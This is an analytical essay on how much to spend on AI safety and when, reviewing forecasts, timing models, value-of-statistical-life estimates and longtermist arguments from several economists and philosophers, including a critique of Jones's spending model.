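In 2014, Ord argued that most research on specific dangers should wait because people see distant problems poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong problem, or one that ordinary AI researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done immediately could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

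Other kinds of work are more useful when they start early. The sooner people find out which problems matter, which Ord called course setting, the less effort they waste. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every year that follows. An early hour spent on recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord therefore recommended building up people and resources over the following decade, then doing more research on specific risks.

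This advice assumed plenty of time. A survey available to Ord gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. Kokotajlo's forecast leaves only about four years, too few for most recruits to train and then recruit others. The same reasoning now favours more direct research than it did in 2014, and researchers also have far more capable models to study.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a further reason to start early. If AI comes late, many people will have worked on its safety by then, and one more researcher will add little. If it comes soon, few will have done so, and one more may matter a great deal. Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work,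 so an extra unit of work is worth 1/r when the total is r. The ratio of the two values is then

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon),

where p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is all the work that people will have done by the time AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though the colleagues thought early AI much less likely. He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now makes the whole field grow in proportion, and work aimed at later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable.

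These numbers are weak evidence because the estimates varied so much. Multiplying the lowest answers for each term in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The strongest part of his argument is that extra work has diminishing returns, which gives funders a reason to prepare for more than one arrival date.

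Suppose each of the two invented projects achieves 70 percent of its effect with half the money, and the effects add up. Splitting the money then removes about 2.5 percent of the risk with the original probabilities, compared with 2.1 percent for B alone. With the 60-20-20 probabilities, it removes 2.6 percent, slightly more than A alone. A funder who can't decide between the forecasts does better by splitting the money in both cases. If returns didn't diminish, putting all the money into the better project would always achieve more on average.

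### How fast to spend

A funder with a large endowment also has to decide how much of it to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who pays for safety research and for influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence accumulate, but both can lose value over time. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with the first spending, then quickly, then levelling off. For each year AGI could arrive, the model multiplies the probability of arrival by the chance of success with the resources built up by then. It adds up the results and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

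With the paper's best-guess inputs, the funder should spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital a year until 2030. The paper estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best rate was about 30 percent a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12 percent if it was 2040 and 10 percent if it was 2050.

For a hard problem, the best spending rate fell much more steeply as timelines lengthened, from 35 percent to about 8 and then 5 percent. A funder with little time has to spend what it has, but one with more time may do better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most. A smaller endowment also favoured saving.

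The best schedule usually did only 5 to 15 percent better than a simple policy of spending just the investment returns. Cook and Corlouer also tested a warning period shortly before AGI, when the funder knows the date and can spend its reserves. A six-month warning, in which the funder could spend 10 percent of its money, raised the expected result by 36 percent. This gives some support to keeping a reserve for the option of spending it later. But the best schedule also called for higher spending before the warning.

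The paper stresses that these figures depend on guesses about interest, difficulty and returns. The model's treatment of other people's research is also crude, which matters most over long periods. The percentages seem less reliable than the general conclusion that short timelines call for faster spending, except where there is too little money to make a difference in time.

### Whether short timelines give more leverage

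In this debate, leverage means how much a given amount of work would improve the outcome if AI arrived at a particular date. It acts as an extra weight on that date. In the example, Projects A and B would tie if a given percentage cut in risk were worth about 1.6 times as much in 2028 as at the later dates.

There are good reasons to give early dates some extra weight. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still argued for a balanced portfolio. In his Forethought essay, he urges governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early AI. He suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early AI, though he says he can't be sure without knowing everything they work on.

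One commenter in *broad timelines*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, accepts Ord's wide range of dates but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. The strongest counterargument, in the commenter's view, is that much work should aim to improve the future in ways other than avoiding disaster, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. The commenter currently rejects both claims but is very unsure.

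Part of the dispute may arise because researchers can start work sooner than funders can spend large sums. An experienced researcher can start work on current models this week. A foundation with a billion dollars needs years to find projects and train staff, so much of its money can't help if AI arrives in 2028. The researcher can reasonably concentrate on early dates while the foundation plans for later ones, even if they share a forecast.

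Some people defend short timelines by arguing that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending. A proposal should therefore state how much risk the work would remove, when it would be ready and how quickly it would become less useful. The possibility of an early catastrophe doesn't justify funding a project that would be ready only afterwards.

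### Safety knowledge as a stock

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the timing of safety research in two preprints dated November 2026. Both cover the run from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan writes the monthly hazard as

(danger of running the current model + danger of building a stronger one) × e^(−S),

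where S is the stock of safety knowledge, which carries over from one model to the next. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, whichever model is running.

Gan then asks what the laboratory gains by pausing development for a month while its usual safety research continues. The net reduction in total hazard is about

m × A − w.

Here m is the knowledge the month adds, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for one more month. At the start of the period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (a 75 percent probability of catastrophe) and w is 0.002, so the pause removes a net hazard of about 0.117. Later, A shrinks because part of the danger has passed, and w grows because the current model is more dangerous. From about month 16, another month of pause adds more hazard than it removes.

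Starting safety research early helps because most of the danger comes near the end. In the scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months, so research done in the first months comes before almost all of the hazard and can still reduce it.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly concludes that a laboratory should give safety research a larger share of its computing power early on, relative to the share that serves customers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining hazard, and customers gain more from each unit of computing power later, when the models are better. In the baseline, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall by at least 10 percent a month. Taking the extra computing power for safety from customers in this way lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to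 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

The result would reverse only if the productivity of safety research grew fast enough as models improved. In the baseline, it would have to more than triple over the period and, at the moment of reversal, be growing by more than 5.5 percent a month. Bostrom (2026) takes a more favourable view of late work. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that in many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The two positions differ partly over how much more researchers can learn from a nearly finished system than from its weaker predecessors, and nobody has measured that difference.

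Gan's baseline assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period, so it also has an evaluation horizon. If all the hazard of running the final model continued afterwards and declined only as safety knowledge grew, 82 percent of the total hazard would come after that period under the paper's main comparison allocation. Research done near the end of the period could then still reduce much of the danger. The advantage of early work would shrink more slowly over time, though the paper finds that early work would keep its advantage.

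All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The group thinks outside safety assessors and a government cap on risk could lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40 percent, and Gan used that estimate to work out how productive safety research would have to be. Other inputs, such as the laboratory's division of computing power, are assumptions.

### Two years or five

The choice of horizon can distort the costs of safety work as well as its benefits. Under one policy in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a laboratory spends twelve months on safety research alone and then carries out its original development plan a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half. The laboratory puts the other seven eighths into safety research until development ends in month 30, and customers receive nothing before then.

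Under the policy, customers lose all of their services over two years, but 13 percent over five years. The total loss is larger over five years because customers also go without services from month 24 to month 30. The percentage is smaller because services grow so fast that five years of them, at full speed, are worth 13.65 times as much as two years.

The policy can truthfully be described as a total loss of service or a 13 percent loss, depending on the horizon, so neither figure is much use unless the horizon is stated. The two-year cut-off also makes the policy look safer than it is, because it leaves out the last six months of development, when the hazard is highest. Over the whole period, the policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent if safety research is 69 percent as productive as in the scenario, and to 2 percent if it is fully as productive.

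A version that gives up fewer services shows the same pattern. The laboratory spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then uses part of its computing power to serve customers. This gives up 4.1 percent of services over five years but about half of services over two years, and it leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe at the productivity the scenario assumes.

Regulators could make the same mistake when they set a budget. The preprint on computing power caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18-month period, which is only 0.37 percent of their services over five years. Gan calculates that applying the 11.5 percent cap to the full five years would permit a loss 31 times as large.

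### Choosing and reporting several horizons

A funder doesn't have to settle when AGI will arrive before it decides what to fund. It can report the results for several horizons, as follows:

1. Take two serious forecasts that disagree and that both describe the event that would create the danger. From each, note the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent.
2. State each project's lag and how quickly its effect fades. Calculate the expected cut in risk up to each of those years, and count the costs over the same years.
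3. Base the decision on the longest horizon that could still affect it. For work that fades, this ends about five halvings after the work is ready, even if the forecast runs for a century. Use the shorter horizons to show how much of the benefit depends on a late arrival.
4. Report the horizon and the probability at which the ranking of the projects changes. If the two forecasts favour different projects and extra money brings diminishing returns, consider splitting the budget.

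For the invented projects, the original probabilities give horizons of 2028, 2033 and 2045. For these horizons, Project A's expected cuts are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 percent, and Project B's are 0, 0.9 and 2.1 percent. The funder would report B as better only if the count runs to 2045 and the chance of danger in 2028 is below about 40 percent.

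## Valuing a lower risk of catastrophe for people alive today

After estimating how much a project would lower the probability of catastrophe, and by when, an analyst still has to put a value on the reduction. One method counts only the lives of people already born. It applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to catastrophe risk, as a transport department does when it evaluates a crash barrier, and it gives large values without relying on benefits in the far future.

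Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a VSL of $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). The sum is less absurd than it looks, because the payment protects all the remaining years of a life, perhaps forty of them. If the danger comes within two decades, people could spread the payment over twenty years at $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

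This is the price of removing the whole risk, which nobody is offering to do. In slides from August 2025, Jones says the calculation is incomplete until it includes how much the spending would reduce the risk. Jones, a Stanford economist, has since gone on leave to work at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote the paper before the move, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter written by a friend of his.

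### Jones's rule for how much to spend

Jones imagines a person who cares only about their own life. The person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. A single danger arrives at the end of a period of T years and kills everyone with probability q(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − q(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption during the period, V is the wellbeing from the rest of life afterwards, and β discounts it. An extra dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the wellbeing the dollar would otherwise have bought. It also lowers the risk by −q′(x), which is worth −q′(x) × βV. Spending is at its best level when the two are equal:

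u′(c) = −q′(x) × βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives a rule for s, the share of income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = [−q′(x)x/q(x)] × q(x) × [βV/(u′(c)c)].

The first factor is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of the rest of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For a rough lower bound, Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). The product of the three is 1.8 percent.

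The full model needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. In Jones's baseline, no amount of money can remove more than half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP cuts it to 0.75 percent. If the danger is ten years away, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The table shows how this result changes when one input is changed at a time.

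| Case | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One later generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one later generation raised the average to 18.4 percent, and allowing risks of up to 10 percent raised it to 20.7 percent. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact right number.

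### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The yearly spending shares look too high even on the paper's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

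The cause seems to be a mismatch of periods. Jones calculates how far spending lowers the risk by treating it as a share of ten years' income, but he measures the value of life as 180 times one year's consumption. The calculation therefore compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If both sides use the ten-year period, the value of life falls from 180 to 18 times consumption, and the rough lower bound falls from 1.8 to 0.18 percent of GDP a year. With this correction, the full model gives a best share of zero for the baseline and for every other case in the table that ignores later generations. With one later generation, it gives about 5 percent.

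The correction doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, which doesn't depend on the model, but it does change how much the case for spending depends on effectiveness. Jones's baseline is pessimistic about effectiveness, since lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point would take about $29 trillion, a year of US GDP. In the slides, he says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion. At a VSL of $10 million, that sum would pay for itself if it lowered Americans' risk by 0.003 percentage points. It would achieve less than half of that reduction in the baseline, but the first $100 billion could easily do better than the baseline implies because the field has had so little money.

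### Which years of life count

The date of a catastrophe affects both the value of the life at stake and the number of years people have to pay for reducing the risk. Jones values the forty years that a 40-year-old American can expect to live at $10 million. If the catastrophe comes in ten years, thirty of those years are left to lose, and he values them at $7.5 million before discounting. If it comes in twenty years, the figure is $5 million. A later date therefore lowers the yearly payment, because people have less life to protect and more time to save up.

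An evaluation that counts only people alive today can still need a long horizon. In the baseline, the money is spent in years 1 to 10 and protects years of life in years 11 to 40. An official who counted each year of life as people lived it would record none of the benefit by year 10 and only a third by year 20, even though everyone who benefits has already been born. Government analysts usually avoid this problem by counting the full value of a statistical life (VSL) in the year when the death would have happened.

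### A planner who pays for ever

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a larger figure from a different thought experiment, in which AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. Consumption will grow by 5 to 40 percent a year forever, unless the AI turns out to have the wrong goals and humanity dies out. A benevolent planner can remove this risk completely by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year forever. If there is a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and, should that not happen, a 1 percent chance of extinction after fifty years, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year. If consumption grows by 30 percent a year and the planner's rate of pure time preference is 3 percent, the planner would give up 87.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction.

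The result follows from a short formula. The paper assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If p is the chance of immediate extinction, g the growth rate and δ the rate of pure time preference, the planner gives up a share

1 − e^(−p(k + g/δ)),

where k is the wellbeing from one year of life at today's consumption. The paper's results imply that k is about 10.8, so a year of life is worth 10.8 years of consumption. The next table applies the same reasoning to a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction. In the 30-year rows, the planner stops counting both payments and benefits after year 30.

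| Growth of consumption | Years counted | Share given up, δ = 3% | Share given up, δ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | All | 18.7% | 50.7% |
| 30% a year | 30 | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| 1.75% a year | All | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| 1.75% a year | 30 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

An infinite horizon matters most when growth is fast and the planner is patient. It raises the planner's payment from 14 to 51 percent of consumption when pure time preference is 0.5 percent, the British Treasury's figure. Most of the extra value belongs to people who haven't been born yet, so the calculation no longer covers only people alive today.

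With slow growth, the horizon makes little difference, and the planner still gives up about 10 percent because Growiec and Prettner value a year of life so highly. Jones's figures make a year worth 4.5 years of consumption (180 divided by 40). With that value, the planner in the last row would give up 4.6 percent, close to the 5 percent from Jones's simple calculation.

Growiec and Prettner present the 10 percent figure as applying to low estimates of the risk, and they link it to AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent. But the two 1 percent risks apply only once AI has taken over, and they illustrate LeCun's view with a 0.5 percent chance of takeover. With that chance included, the planner would give up only about 0.14 percent of consumption, at 30 percent growth and 3 percent time preference.

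Some of the paper's assumptions make the figure smaller. If extra consumption adds less and less wellbeing as people get richer, as most studies of individual behaviour suggest, the planner would give up almost everything to avoid extinction. Still, all these figures are the most the planner would pay for complete safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale, but the figures don't show how much to spend on measures that only partly reduce the risk.

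### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments could justify far more spending under the rules they already use. From Ord's published estimates, they derive a chance of about 1.85 percent per decade that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least five billion people. That gives each American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

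They then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and AI safety and governance research. In their judgment, it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value this as follows:

1. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five in nine of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
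2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and the discount rate is 7 percent, the present value is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. The benefits from those years alone are worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

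The weakest step in the argument is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own. They think the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is a modest claim but still a judgment. Under Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. The two estimates cover different dangers, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the twentyfold difference matters more than any choice between the usual discount rates.

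The package is also weak evidence about the value of AI spending on its own. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the benefit comes from that part. The AI work could provide more benefit per dollar than anything else in the package, or the package could pass the test because of its pandemic measures alone, which they think would be worth funding just to prevent another Covid-19.

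Their argument for cost-benefit analysis is political as well as economic. If governments treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss, they would have to impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk. Voters would throw out a government that, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Under cost-benefit analysis, citizens rarely have to pay much more than their own safety is worth to them, and US agencies already have to use it for major regulations.

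Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk nearly as much as a longtermist policy would. The best measures save enough present lives to justify their cost, and later measures add less because they guard against dangers that earlier ones have reduced. The analysis can also count what voters would pay to protect the distant future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year towards refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on the refuges.

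The claim about diminishing returns is plausible for pandemics, where the options for reducing risk are fairly well known, but it is less certain for AI. If AI safety turned out to be a hard problem, most of the reduction in risk might come from large, late spending that fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### What the asteroid programme implies

People's choices about cars and jobs may be a poor guide to what a society will pay to avoid extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) instead considers US spending on asteroid defense. Like AI, an asteroid impact could kill everyone, and a country that prevents one protects the whole world. In 2022, NASA's DART mission showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path.

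Chevalier puts the risk of an impact that would be fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that the country's efforts have halved it. Over ten years this lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 American lives on average. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

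The cost per life depends on the horizon. Chevalier assumes the programme has permanently halved the risk but counts only ten years of protection. Over forty years, the cost would be below $0.2 million per life, before discounting and upkeep. The calculation also understates the cost by treating smaller asteroids that could destroy a city as if each would kill every American. These asteroids account for almost half of the 2.4 in a million. Without them, the ten-year calculation gives about $1.2 million per life.

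A low cost per life saved doesn't prove that people place a low value on life. Platypus Economics reports that airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, which is also $1.2 million per life, while the government values each life at around $10 million. To infer a value from the asteroid programme, Chevalier has to assume that the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. She acknowledges that if more protection would have cost more, the implied value is higher.

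Even so, she thinks the country spends little compared with what the usual VSL would justify, and she offers several explanations. People may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may also have trouble judging very small probabilities, in which case low spending is a mistake and no reason to lower the VSL. The survey she cites fits the second explanation better, since only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

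Another explanation is that each country would like others to pay. Jones cites Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. But as Chevalier points out, people who stayed at home protected themselves first, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens before anyone else. A country that pays for AI safety can't keep the benefit to itself. Worse, if it slows its own AI development, others may take more risks to catch up. The VSL can show what a country's safety is worth to its citizens, but not whether they will agree to pay for it.

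### Whether the VSL applies to the death of everyone

Economists estimate the VSL from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, that fall on one person at a time. A catastrophe would threaten many people at once, and a 1 percent risk of one is a hundred times larger. People can't keep paying at the same rate as the risk grows. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Multiplying $10 million by 1 percent therefore overstates what people could pay at once, though the error is smaller if they pay over decades. This error hardly affects the value of a single programme that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or less.

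The other difference is that everyone would die together. Chevalier notes that Jones has to assume the loss of all human life equals the sum of the individual losses. A person who dies in a car crash leaves behind a family, savings that someone can use and work that others can finish. Extinction would destroy these too, which suggests that the sum is too low even without counting future generations.

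Growiec and Prettner argue that evolution should have favoured more caution about shared risks than about private ones, because a population can replace individuals who die separately but not if all of them die at once. They accept that people may therefore tolerate a risk to their own lives that they wouldn't accept for humanity. Shulman and Thornley would also raise the VSL because an engineered plague or famine after a nuclear war could be a worse way to die than an accident. British and American officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents for the same reason.

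Other philosophers think extinction is bad only because it harms those who die. On their view, the sum of individual losses is the whole loss, and the ordinary VSL measures this. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to add to that sum. A government that wants a figure few citizens would dispute can reasonably start with the plain sum, as long as it doesn't treat it as exact.

### Cheaper ways to save a life

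Some critics object to all of this spending because they see no reason to pay millions of dollars to save a life when good global health charities can save one for about $5,000.

The $10 million figure measures what people would give up to make themselves safer, while the $5,000 figure is the cost of saving a stranger's life in a poor country. A government choosing between AI safety and its citizens' private consumption needs the first figure. Its citizens already pay far more than $5,000 per life saved for airbags, and that spending isn't wasteful just because malaria nets save lives for less.

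A donor who has already decided to give the money away should compare the cost of each life saved. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, their package would save about five million lives worldwide on average (0.1 percent of five billion), at up to $80,000 each. If it reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost would be $16,000 each. In both cases, a donor who counts only people alive today would do better with the health charity than with the package as a whole. The AI part might compare better, but only if its $10 billion saved more than two million lives on average (under $5,000 each), which would require lowering the decade's risk by at least 0.04 percentage points.

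## Counting future generations

Counting people who haven't been born yet can reverse the result of the comparison with health charities. Longtermism is the view that what people should do today depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast it with familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which cover decades or perhaps a century. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away.

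### Why most of the value lies beyond any cut-off

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought extinction would be many times worse because it would also prevent all later lives, even though the death toll is only slightly higher.

The most restrictive estimate of future population in *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives a century. That makes 100 trillion (10^14) future lives. A sixty-year horizon, the British standard for railways, would include about 0.006 percent of them. On this estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that even a tiny reduction in this risk has enormous expected value.

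Their main estimate is 10^24 lives, which allows for the settlement of space and for conscious digital minds. The table shows how many lives $100 would save on average under three estimates of the number of future lives. Malaria nets save about 0.025 lives for the same money.

| Use of the money | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
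| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If humanity stays on Earth, only AI safety does better than the nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill judge that AI has at least a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. They consider these figures very cautious but concede that no hard data support them. When they wrote, the field's largest funder spent less than $30 million a year on it, compared with an estimated $400 million in 2025, so the next billion dollars may now achieve less.

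The argument also requires that it is bad for future people never to exist. Many philosophers reject this, because people who are never born can't be worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a huge population alive, for example under a dictator who uses AI to stay in power indefinitely. Preventing such an outcome would improve the lives of people who will exist either way.

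### How later risks shorten the horizon

A programme that prevents extinction this century gains little if humanity dies out in the next one. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this matters. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value from this century onwards is

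v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v,

whatever r is. At a risk of 20 percent, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century's value. At a risk of 2 percent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, and the gain is again half a century's value. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value.

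If a programme instead reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 points gains half a century's value when the risk is 0.2 percent a century, but only a hundredth as much when it is 20 percent.

At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, a fifth of the benefit comes in the present century and 99 percent within 21 centuries. An evaluation that stopped after one century would understate the benefit by a factor of five. If humanity were certain to last a million years, the same cut-off would understate it by a factor of ten thousand.

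Thorstad tests several ways to restore the vast value of reducing risk without assuming that the danger will pass. If the value of a century grew in proportion to its number, so that the tenth was worth ten times the first, halving a 20 percent risk this century would gain 2.5 times the value of the present century. If value grew with the square of the number, the gain would be 22.5 times the present century's value. Halving the risk in every century, with no growth in value, would gain five times the present century's value. These benefits are large but far smaller than the trillions of lives in the table.

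The risk may be lower than Thorstad's figure of 20 percent. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Nicholas Stern's estimate of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of that rate, 10,000 years. Someone who found both rates equally credible would expect 5,500 years. That average corresponds to a constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year, much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. A lower risk raises the value of removing a fixed number of percentage points, but halving this century's risk still gains half a century's value.

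### Whether the present danger is temporary

Halving this century's risk is worth much more if the danger later passes. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 percent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth a hundred centuries, compared with five if the risk stayed at 20 percent. Halving this century's risk therefore gains ten centuries' value, twenty times as much as it would if the risk stayed constant.

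Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Safety work today has high value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The next table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the gain from halving this century's risk, measured in multiples of one century's value.

| Centuries of danger at 20 percent each | Later risk 1 percent | Later risk 0.1 percent |
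|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 80 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| No end to the danger | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thorstad compares this to a person's own risk of death. Someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but would have a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces that risk every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

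Sagan thought the danger arises because humanity has gained power faster than wisdom, and Toby Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does. Thorstad objects that neither explains how greater wisdom would cut the risk many times over. For example, a world government would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's, but it would have less than seven times as many people to protect as China or India does now, since each has more than 15 percent of the world's population.

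Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose, so a society that uses its resources well moves more and more workers into safety work. In his model, the risk may rise for centuries but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology. The model also assumes that the world spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the cost to others.

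Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. An engineered disease or a hostile AI system could probably reach a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but humanity probably won't establish them for many millennia.

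Advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every later risk. Thorstad attributes this idea to Bostrom and leaves it aside because it raises too many separate questions. It may be the most important argument to consider when evaluating AI safety spending. If one transition to advanced AI permanently settles humanity's prospects, making that transition safer protects everything that follows. Greaves and MacAskill worry about this permanence because it would also make a bad outcome last.

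The main reason to doubt that the danger will pass is that technology created it and will keep advancing. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of today's worst risks. Future inventions may create more risks.

A funder doesn't have to accept the hypothesis to be influenced by it. Suppose the funder gives a 10 percent chance to one century of danger followed by a risk of 0.1 percent, and a 90 percent chance to a constant 20 percent risk. Halving this century's risk then gains

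0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 10.5

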